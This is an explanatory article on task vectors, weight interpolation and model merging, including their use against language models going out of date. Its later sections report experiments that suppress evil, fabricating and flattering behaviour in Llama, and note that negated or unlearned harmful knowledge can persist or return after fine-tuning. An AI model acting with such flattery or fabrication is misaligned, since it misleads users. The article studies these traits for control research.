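# Task arithmetic and weight interpolation: editing pretrained models, and the limits of these edits for tracking change over time

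## Background: model weights, fine-tuning and why models go out of date

Task arithmetic and weight interpolation change what a trained neural network does by calculating directly with its weights, the numbers set during training, instead of training it further. For example, researchers can subtract the weights of one version of a model from those of another, scale the difference and add it to a third version, or average the weights of all three. They can then run the result as a model. Researchers first used such edits to add or remove particular abilities, and later tried using them to move a language model towards the text of a chosen year or month without retraining it.

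### Weights as a point in space

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities with a neural network, a large web of small units that multiply the numbers they receive by other numbers and pass on the result. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call each number that training sets a parameter and distinguish two kinds, weights and biases. The literature on model editing mostly uses "weights" for both, and the difference does not matter here. The open model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and the largest models have trillions.

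These numbers form a vector when listed in a fixed order. A toy model with three weights, such as (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), is a point in three-dimensional space, and a model with 405 billion weights is a point in a space of 405 billion dimensions. The arithmetic is the same in both spaces and is done one coordinate at a time.

Suppose more training moves the toy model to (0.3, −1.0, 0.1). Subtracting the old list from the new one gives (0.1, 0, −0.4). This difference can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction (raise the first weight a little, lower the third by four times as much). Adding half the arrow to the original model gives a point midway between the two models. Subtracting the arrow from the original model gives (0.1, −1.0, 0.9), a model that no training run produced.

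This arithmetic requires the two models to share an architecture, so that their lists of weights have the same length and each position refers to the same connection in the network. Even then, the new point is not guaranteed to be a usable model, because a network's output depends on its weights in a very non-linear way and most points in the space do not give usable models.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

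A network's weights start as more or less random numbers. In pretraining, developers feed the network text, much of it from snapshots of the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar and many facts, because both help with prediction. The result is a base model, and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the list of all its weights.

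Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It starts at $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and ends at another point in the same space. The dataset can be raw text, in which case the model still learns to predict the next token, and some authors call this "continued pretraining". It can also be labelled, with each text paired with the output the model should give, such as a tweet with its author's party or an article with its summary. Labelled text costs much more to produce than raw text, which matters when a model has to keep up with change over time. Prompting, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged, so whatever a model picks up from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

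Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model for each task, which is very expensive for a large model. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021), is the usual way round this. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA freezes such a table, $\theta_0$, and learns a correction to it in the form of two thin tables multiplied together. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), which describes a later variant, an input $x$ then gives the output

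$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x.$$

If $\theta_0$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $\theta_B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, and $\theta_A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The rank $r$ is far smaller than $k$ or $d$. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $\theta_B$ usually starts at zero, so the correction is also zero and training begins at the base model. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and a third of the GPU memory. On the four models it tested, quality matched or exceeded that of full fine-tuning.

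After training, one can multiply the two thin tables together and add the product to the frozen one, $\theta = \theta_0 + \theta_B\theta_A$, which gives a table of the original size. A model fine-tuned with LoRA therefore becomes an ordinary full-length list of weights, and one can subtract the base model's weights from it as with any other fine-tuned model. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) used this method, with a rank of 8, for the two larger of the three models they studied in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*.

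### Four measures

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For a text of $N$ tokens it is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, inverted and adjusted for length:

$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N}.$$

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language of three words, *red*, *blue* and *green*. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on the text "red red red red blue", because it has three equally likely options at every step. A model that gives *red* a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary. They are also too low if the test text was in the training data, which is easy to overlook when nobody knows exactly what a base model was trained on.

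ROUGE-L, one of a family of measures from *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), compares a machine-written summary with one written by a person. It uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and a higher score is better. In the paper's example, the human version is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" has three of the four words in the same order and scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" has only two and scores 0.5. A plain count of shared words would rate the two equally.

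Macro F1 measures how well a model classifies. For each class, precision ($P$) is the share of items given that label that belong to the class, and recall ($R$) is the share of items in the class that received the label. The F1 score for a class is $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 is the average of these scores, which counts every class equally, however rare. For example, if eight of ten tweets are by Democrats and two are by Republicans, a classifier that labels all ten "Democrat" has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans, so its macro F1 is 0.44. Papers often multiply F1 and ROUGE by 100 and report the results in points.

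Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|},$$

where $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and $|a|$ is the length of $a$. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. Applied to the arrows that lead from one base model to two fine-tuned ones, it measures whether the two rounds of training pushed the weights in similar directions.

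### Temporal misalignment

Language changes, and so do the things people write about. Models usually perform worse when their training text and test text come from different periods, a mismatch researchers call temporal misalignment. The common way of testing language models used to hide this effect, because developers split a collection of web text at random into training and test sets, so both covered the same years.

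In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two models on equal amounts of text, one on documents up to September 2017 and the other on a set that included 2018 and 2019, and tested both on text from those last two years. The outdated model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection, and the gap grew as the test months got further from its training period. Its predictions of proper nouns and numbers deteriorated fastest. On words that had only just become common, such as "Novichok", its perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 over all words. A model with 448 million parameters became outdated at the same rate as one with 287 million, but this is weak evidence about models a thousand times that size.

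Perplexity doesn't directly measure how well models do the tasks people use them for. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) therefore measured the drop in performance on eight tasks, mostly with GPT-2, an earlier and smaller relative of GPT-3. Over five years, the drop ranged from 40 points of F1 for guessing a US politician's party from a tweet to 1 point for guessing the star rating of a restaurant review. A party classifier fine-tuned on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about what tossing a coin would score. The classifier fine-tuned on tweets from 2020 also did worse on older tweets, scoring 78.0 on its own year and 45.8 on 2015.

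Changes in language explain only part of that collapse. In the 2015 data, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one. By 2020 the ratio had reversed, so the older classifier had also learned the wrong proportions. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate the two effects.

One obvious remedy is to train the base model further on raw text from the target period before fine-tuning it on the old labels. For the 2015 party classifier, this raised the score on 2020 tweets from 48.4 to 50.8, still far below the 78.0 reached with labels from 2020. On a task of classifying scientific terms, with labels from 1980–1999 and a test on 2010–2016, it raised the score from 57.2 to 66.8. But training on raw text from 1980–1999 raised it to 66.4, so nearly all the gain came from seeing more scientific text, regardless of its date.

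Models newer than those in these early studies also go out of date. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a news-summarisation model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and found that the model trained once ended up with a perplexity about 30% higher. They add that even large models like GPT-4 and Gemini decay this way.

### Knowledge cutoffs

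A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. The word "COVID-19" is in practice absent from text written before late 2019, so a model with an earlier cutoff could not have learned it. Lazaridou and colleagues show the effect on facts with 438 questions of the form "Who is the [government role] of [country/state] in [month/year]?" They trained a series of models on news, with yearly cutoffs from 2012 to 2019, and tested each on office-holders in 2019. Accuracy was substantially lower for models with earlier cutoffs.

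Many current systems get around the cutoff by calling a search engine and adding the results to the prompt. This makes sense for questions that a document can answer. When Lazaridou and colleagues supplied the relevant article along with questions about news from 2009, a model with data up to the end of 2008 and one with data up to the end of 2009 both scored an F1 of 0.47. But a search result is unlikely to fix a classifier with stale labels, because the classifier's problem is an outdated association between wording and party rather than one missing fact.

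The cutoff is only an upper limit on the dates of the training text. A fine-tuned model has both a pretraining cutoff and a date for its fine-tuning data. A base model with a 2019 cutoff, fine-tuned on news from 2015, has already been pretrained on text from the four years after that news. Anyone who attributes a time-related effect to the fine-tuning has to account for that later text.

### Why a cheap edit is attractive

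The most direct way to update an outdated model is to train a new one on newer text. Lazaridou and colleagues warned in 2021 that retraining from scratch each time would cost more and more as models grew, and Madaan and colleagues call frequent retraining economically impractical. Smaller updates are also possible. In one experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues kept training an outdated model on each new document as it arrived. This slowed the decline in its performance, and updating only the 198,000 bias terms worked nearly as well as updating all 287 million parameters, but the model also forgot some of what it had learned about older text.

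Even with unlimited computing power, a researcher may lack the right data. Nylund and colleagues point out that software can scrape raw text automatically, while labelled datasets lag behind because people have to make them. An archive may also have gaps, with examples from 2012 and 2016 but none from the years between. No text exists yet for future periods.

Arithmetic on weights would avoid much of this if it worked. Adding a scaled difference to a base model takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. The edit requires models that are already fine-tuned, but no further gradient descent or training data.

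## Task vectors: subtracting, scaling, adding and negating

Most edits of this kind start with one subtraction. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took a model fine-tuned on a task, subtracted the base model's weights from it and called the result a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Adding this vector to the base model, multiplied by a scaling coefficient $\lambda$, gives the edited model:

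$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\tau.$$

A coefficient of 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, and a negative one moves the weights the opposite way.

The toy model from earlier starts with weights (0.2, −1.0, 0.5). Fine-tuning on task A moves them to (0.3, −1.0, 0.1), as in the earlier example, and fine-tuning on task B from the same starting point moves them to (0.2, −0.7, 0.6). Subtracting the starting weights from each result gives the task vectors $\tau_A$ = (0.1, 0, −0.4) and $\tau_B$ = (0, 0.3, 0.1).

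| Edit | Calculation | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add both | $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \tau_A + \tau_B$ | (0.3, −0.7, 0.2) |
| Add both, scaled by 0.5 | $\theta_{\text{pre}} + 0.5(\tau_A + \tau_B)$ | (0.25, −0.85, 0.35) |
| Negate A | $\theta_{\text{pre}} - \tau_A$ | (0.1, −1.0, 0.9) |
| Negate A, scaled by 0.5 | $\theta_{\text{pre}} - 0.5\,\tau_A$ | (0.15, −1.0, 0.7) |

Only task A changes the first weight and only task B changes the second, so the sum includes both changes without conflict. Task B raises the third weight to 0.6, but it ends at 0.2 in the sum because task A lowers it by more. Researchers call this interference. The second row is also the plain average of the two fine-tuned models, which shows how close adding is to averaging.

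### Negation

Ilharco and colleagues first tested whether subtracting a task vector makes a model forget the task. They used CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with written descriptions, which can classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image collections: car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, scenes and two sets of satellite photographs. They then subtracted each vector from the base model and measured accuracy on that collection (the target) and on ImageNet, a large general collection that served as a control. These are the averages for the largest of the three CLIP models, in per cent:

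| Model | Target accuracy | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Negated task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model in reverse to make correct answers less probable, wiped out accuracy on the target task and most of the accuracy on the control task. The random vector is the more useful comparison. It lowered control accuracy as much as the negated vector did, but it lowered target accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 46 for the negated vector. The direction of the task vector therefore matters, not just the size of the change to the weights.

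The loss on the control task is small partly because of how the coefficient was chosen. Ilharco and colleagues tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the base model's control accuracy. The experiment therefore measures how far target accuracy falls within that limit.

Subtracting a task vector also made GPT-2 less toxic. The vector came from fine-tuning the model on online comments with high toxicity ratings. The edited model then generated a thousand texts, each starting from the words "I don't care if this is controversial". For GPT-2 Large, the share that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to 16.9, the largest increase the selection rule allowed. Fine-tuning on harmless comments instead gave worse results, with 1.8% of texts marked as toxic and a perplexity of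 17.2. The effect of subtraction was weaker in GPT-2 Small, where the share of toxic texts fell from 3.7% to 2.5%.

Negation works best when fine-tuning has greatly improved the model. Across the image tasks, the more fine-tuning had raised a model's accuracy, the more subtracting the task vector reduced it. A model that already shows a behaviour strongly gains little from further training on it, so the resulting vector gives a poor direction to move away from. Negation should therefore work least well on models with the worst behaviour, where removing it matters most.

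### Addition

To put several skills into one model, Ilharco and colleagues added the CLIP vectors together. They divided the combined model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned for it, so 100% means that the two are equally accurate. Pairs of vectors reached 98.9% on average. With all eight vectors, the best model reached 91.2%, whereas a single model trained on all eight datasets reached 99.4%. Adding vectors requires no joint training or access to the original data, but the result is about eight points below joint training. Many later papers try to close this gap. For example, *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) proposes fine-tuning only the weights to which the model's output is least sensitive.

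Addition also worked on models that other people had trained. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six versions of the text model T5, fine-tuned for tasks as different as summarising news and judging film reviews, and pairs of their vectors reached 96.7%. They also tried to improve four T5 text classifiers by adding a vector from one of 427 public models, using held-out data to pick the best vector for each classifier. The average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain for such a large search.

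### Analogy

The third operation is for cases where labels are missing. If task A is to task B as task C is to task D, one can estimate the vector for D from the other three:

$$\hat\tau_D = \tau_C + (\tau_B - \tau_A).$$

Suppose someone wants to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative but has only labelled Amazon reviews and raw text from both sites. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5 separately on the labelled Amazon reviews, the raw Amazon text and the raw Yelp text, which gave three task vectors. They subtracted the raw Amazon vector from the raw Yelp vector to represent the change from Amazon's writing to Yelp's, then added the result to the Amazon sentiment vector to estimate a Yelp sentiment vector.

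For the middle-sized T5, the analogy raised accuracy on Yelp from 92.3% to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% using real Yelp labels. With Amazon as the target, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 92.7%, compared with 93.2% using real labels. The largest T5 had less room to improve, and its accuracy on Yelp rose from 95.0% to 95.1%. The analogy recovers much of what the missing labels would have added in some cases, but here the labels added only a point or two. Nylund and colleagues later replaced the two websites with two years, where the gap in accuracy can be far larger.

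A second experiment used photographs and hand-drawn sketches of the same objects. A vector for recognising sketched lions, for example, can be made by adding the vector for photographed lions to the one for sketched dogs and subtracting the one for photographed dogs. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 points across three CLIP models, about as much as labelling a hundred examples would add. Most of the gain was on sketches. In the smallest model, accuracy rose by 7 and 8 points on the two groups of sketches but barely changed on the two groups of photographs, where it was already high.

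### Choosing λ

All these results depend on a good value of $\lambda$, and there is no formula for choosing one. Ilharco and colleagues tried a range of values and scored each on held-out validation data. This takes little compute, because testing each value requires little more than one evaluation.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly if each vector gets its own coefficient. With 21 possible values for each of eight vectors, there are about 38 billion combinations, so the addition experiments used a single coefficient for the whole sum. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, but the best value varied a lot between sets of tasks. The sketch experiment also tried three separate coefficients, which gained another 0.7 points but took about a thousand evaluations instead of ten.

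Other work finds similar curves with peaks in different places. *Look the Other Way* (2025) uses negation to design molecules, by fine-tuning a model on molecules that lack a wanted property and subtracting the resulting vector. The success rate rises with $\lambda$, levels off at around 0.3 to 0.5 and then falls, because the model produces fewer valid molecules as its weights move further from the base model. *NegMerge* (2024) reports that negation is also sensitive to the fine-tuning settings, so two vectors for the same task can differ in how well they make a model forget it.

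The larger requirement is data. Tuning $\lambda$ for negation requires held-out examples of both the behaviour to remove and a control task, and it protects only the abilities that the control task measures. Analogies have a more basic problem because they are meant for targets without labels. The Yelp estimate was trained without Yelp labels, but the procedure still chose between coefficients, and scoring them by accuracy requires labelled examples from somewhere. Someone with no labels for the target has to use a coefficient tuned on a similar task, which may not suit the target.

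### Instruction and language vectors

These experiments used models that are small and old by today's standards, but the method has spread. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) includes task vectors in merging, which it describes as a mainstream part of language-model development. One popular use is for languages that lack the large set of good examples needed to teach a base model to follow instructions. English has such a set, but most languages don't. Developers of open models often release both a base model and a version that follows instructions, and the difference between their weights is a ready-made task vector.

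*Chat Vector* (2023) introduced this use with Meta's Llama 2. One first trains the base model further on raw text in the new language, which gives $\theta_{\text{CP}}$ (for "continued pretraining"), and then adds the difference:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{CP}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

Here the vector is added to a model derived from the base model, not to the base model itself. This assumes that learning to follow instructions and learning a language change the weights in ways that don't interfere with each other.

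In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried adding an instruction vector with two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. They first trained the base models on 784 million tokens of Cantonese and Hong Kong-related text, which took 103 hours of processor time for the smaller one. Adding the vector required no training. On a multiple-choice test about Hong Kong and Cantonese, the smaller model (8 billion parameters) scored 3.18% higher than Alibaba's own instruction-following version. The larger model (30 billion) scored 2.55% lower, mostly because of English exam questions, where it had trouble ending about 4% of its answers.

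The edit also had a side effect that multiple-choice scores did not show. Given a maths problem in Cantonese, the edited 8B model found the right answer but reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as Alibaba's version does. The vector had transferred the donor's reasoning language along with its ability to follow instructions. Getting the model to reason in Cantonese took several more rounds of training, the last of which used 441 GPU-hours.

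Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, ran a broader test with Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish. They trained base models on about 3.5 billion tokens of each language and combined each one with the instruction-following version of the same model. For Qwen3 8B, task arithmetic gave these scores (the first two columns are accuracy on multiple-choice tests, the last two the share of instructions followed):

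| Language | Knowledge, original | Knowledge, edited | Instructions, original | Instructions, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 44.1 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Galician | 56.5 | 57.3 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Catalan | 59.4 | 58.1 | 74.6 | 77.7 |
| Spanish | 64.0 | 63.6 | 80.7 | 81.0 |

Scores in Basque rose by almost 12 points, with no losses. Knowledge test scores hardly changed in the other three languages, which the model already knew better. With Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, instruction-following rose from 40.2 to 50.7 in Basque but fell from 58.7 to 35.0 in Galician. Valero and colleagues conclude that no merging method is best in every case and that each pair of model and language needs its own test. Coefficients between 0.5 and 1 usually worked, but models made by task arithmetic collapsed at about 1.5 or more.

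Results elsewhere are just as uneven. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) added instruction vectors to models adapted to rare programming languages, and the rate of correct programs rose by 12% on average and by up to 33%. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) did the same for Galician, Swahili and Urdu. Scores on a logical inference test improved in all three languages, but maths scores fell in Galician, and general knowledge scores fell in Galician and Urdu. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) adds reasoning vectors in the same way. Instruction vectors are therefore worth trying first when instruction data are missing, provided someone checks the results in the language concerned.

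In all these cases, the donor and recipient descend from the same base model. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) suggests that this restriction comes from the weights rather than from what models learn. It measured how fine-tuning shifts the match between images and text prompts, which can be compared across models of any shape. These shifts were more similar between different models fine-tuned on the same task (mean cosine 0.47) than between copies of one model fine-tuned on different tasks (0.23).

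### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunings

As the Cantonese model shows, a task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, wanted or not. A model fine-tuned on toxic comments also learns the length, topics and spelling of online comments. One way to remove the unwanted changes is to fine-tune the base model twice, on datasets that show opposite behaviours but are otherwise similar, and subtract one model's weights from the other's.

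Suppose the first fine-tuning moves the toy model by (0.1, 0.2, 0) and the second by (0.1, −0.2, 0). The 0.1 is what both runs learned from the shared format, and the 0.2 is the behaviour. Subtracting the second movement from the first gives (0, 0.4, 0), which removes the shared part and doubles the behaviour. The cosine between the two movements is −0.6, but it would be −1 without the shared part.

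Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, did this with pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. They trained one model to prefer the more helpful answers and another, with the labels swapped, to prefer the less helpful ones. They did the same for harmlessness. In three models, the cosines between opposite vectors lay between −0.47 and −0.71, far from the −1 that exact opposites would give.

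Using the full difference also worked better than using only the "good" half. For Llama 3.1 8B, the helpfulness score rose from 1.45 to 2.00 and the harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25. Some of this gain could come from taking a bigger step rather than from cancelling the shared part, because the difference between two nearly opposite vectors is almost twice as long as either of them.

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly, as baselines for their own method, which needs no fine-tuning. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to act evil, make things up or flatter the user, and had another language model score the strength of each trait from 0 to 100. They also tested the edited models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the unedited model scores 77.1.

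| Trait | Unedited | Plain vector negated | Difference negated | Maths, plain vector | Maths, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Making things up | 97.5 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 75.6 | 0.3 |
| Flattery | 92.1 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

The difference suppressed every trait more strongly, also in Qwen 2.5, but in one case it destroyed the model's ability to do maths. That model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.3 to 64.2, so someone using MMLU as the only control task could have missed the damage. A better coefficient might have prevented it, since Perin and colleagues chose the coefficient that best strengthened each trait and flipped its sign without retuning it for suppression. Stacking edits carries a similar risk. Negating three plain vectors at once lowered the maths score to 32.9.

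### What negation leaves in the model

A low score after negation doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In one of the CLIP results, negation cut the largest model's accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.4% to 2.7%. A model that couldn't tell the ten digits apart would be right about 10% of the time. A model can score well below that only if its output still depends on which digit is in the picture. The negated model seems more likely to have learned to give wrong answers than to have forgotten what digits look like.

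Unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, has the same problem. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that fine-tuning a language model on harmful material and negating the vector did not remove all of its harmful knowledge. This is difficult partly because a network doesn't store each piece of knowledge separately. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, treat the vector of a fine-tuned model as a mixture of things to forget and things to keep. They try to learn the first component and subtract only that, while limiting how much the edit affects the second.

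Suppressed behaviour can also come back. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models with a different kind of weight edit, one that pushes the network's internal signals in a chosen direction. Further fine-tuning often brought the old behaviour back, even though it reversed at most 2% of the edit in any run and mostly changed the weights in other directions. A negated task vector may be no more permanent, especially if the model is trained further.

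## Interpolating, averaging and merging weights

Scaling a task vector is the same operation as taking a weighted average of two models. If the fine-tuned model gets a weight of $\alpha$ and the base model gets the rest, then

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\tau.$$

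So $\alpha$ has the same role as $\lambda$ in the previous section. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the new model lies on the straight line between the two originals, and the edit is called interpolation. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the new model lies past the fine-tuned one on that line.

Averaging several fine-tuned models works the same way. For $k$ models with a shared base,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i.$$

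Averaging eight models therefore adds the sum of their task vectors, scaled by 1/8 (0.125), to the base model. Task addition allows other coefficients. With a coefficient of 0.3, which is in the range that often worked for CLIP, adding the eight vectors moves the weights 2.4 times as far from the base model as averaging does.

### Between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Researchers interpolated between models before they spoke of task vectors. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, wanted to fix a side effect of fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rises, but accuracy on unusual pictures of the same objects falls. They measured the second effect with five "shifted" test sets, which include sketches, paintings, sculptures and photographs that had fooled another network. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning),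 fine-tunes the model as usual and then interpolates between the old and new weights. For a large CLIP model, it gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Interpolated, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Interpolated, best $\alpha$ for each column | 87.1 | 77.4 |

The halfway model beat both originals on both measures. The scores in the last row are slightly optimistic because $\alpha$ was chosen using the test results, but they are only a little better than those for a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing else is known about the task.

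Part of the explanation comes from a simpler case, in which fine-tuning changes only the network's last layer. The outputs are then a linear function of the changed weights, so averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as running both models and averaging their outputs. The base model was usually more confident on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model was usually more confident on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the averaged output therefore tended to follow the model that handled that kind of image better. When fine-tuning changes every layer, averaging the weights is no longer equivalent to averaging the outputs, and it is much less obvious that the halfway model should work at all.

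Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, used the same formula to improve a model on tasks it did poorly on while preserving its accuracy on others. They fine-tuned CLIP on each of nine image tasks where it did poorly, and chose $\alpha$ using held-out examples from both that task and one CLIP already did well. Accuracy rose by 15 to 60 points on the nine tasks and fell by less than one point on ImageNet. Stopping fine-tuning early or lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) can give similar trade-offs, but each new trade-off takes another training run, while interpolation needs only one run to try different values of $\alpha$. Larger models were easier to patch, probably because fine-tuning changes them less.

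They also compared three ways of patching all nine tasks in one model:

- Joint patching fine-tunes on all the datasets together and interpolates once. With the larger CLIP model, it came within 0.5 points of using a separate specialised model for each task.
- Sequential patching fine-tunes on one task, interpolates, and starts the next task from the result. It came close to joint patching, especially in larger models.
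- Parallel patching fine-tunes a separate copy for each task and mixes the copies with the base model. It did worst.

Parallel patching is the same as task addition, since mixing the base model with $k$ fine-tuned copies gives $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \alpha_i\tau_i$. It did worst of the patching methods, which is consistent with later task arithmetic experiments, where adding vectors did worse than joint training. Sequential patching is the natural choice when data arrive over time, and interpolation matters a lot there. In a smaller CLIP model, fine-tuning on one task after another without interpolation lowered the combined score (the average of accuracy on the new and old tasks) by 4.6 points, while interpolating after each task raised it by 11 points.

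### Model soups

Developers normally fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version that does best on held-out data and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the weights of these versions and called the result a soup. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup starts with the best version and tries adding the others from best to worst, keeping each one only if accuracy on the held-out data does not fall, so it can't do worse on those data than the best single model.

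"Model soups" fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times, with randomly chosen training settings. The ensemble in the last row runs the models separately and averages their outputs.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup used only five of the 72 models and came close to the ensemble, even though it takes no more compute to run than one model. The uniform soup was slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet because it included some poor models. With a much larger image model, the greedy soup combined 14 of 58 versions and reached 90.94%, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the version that did best on the held-out data. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra compute if the 58 versions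 already exist.

Soups helped less with text. On four text classification tasks, greedy soups of models fine-tuned from BERT, an early language model, improved two scores by 0.5 and 0.7 points and left the other two unchanged. Each of these soups combined models trained on the same task with different settings. Soups can also combine models trained on different data, as Nylund and colleagues later did with models fine-tuned on text from different years.

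### Linear mode connectivity

Interpolation works only if the models between the two endpoints also work. Two models are linearly mode-connected if the error stays low all along the straight line between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured this with an error barrier, the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two endpoints:

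$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2\big) - \tfrac12\big(E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big).$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two lists of weights and $E$ is the error rate. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and treated a barrier below two percentage points as no barrier.

"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" describes training two copies of a network from the same random starting weights, on the same images in different random orders. For all but the smallest network, interpolating between the trained copies' weights raised error to the level of random guessing. This rise disappeared when a single network was trained for long enough before being copied. The shared training had to last about 3% of the total for a small network on small images, and about 20% for a larger one on ImageNet.

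Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share all of their pretraining. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned an ImageNet model twice on each of several tasks, including photographs, quick drawings and chest X-rays, and found no barrier between the two resulting models. Two networks trained on the same task from random weights did have a barrier between them, even when they started from the same random weights. They were also much further apart, with a distance of 815 on the photographs, compared with 193 for the two fine-tuned models.

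Distance matters because the loss surface can only bend so sharply. If $L$ is an upper limit on its curvature and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, then the midpoint of two models satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} + \frac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2.$$

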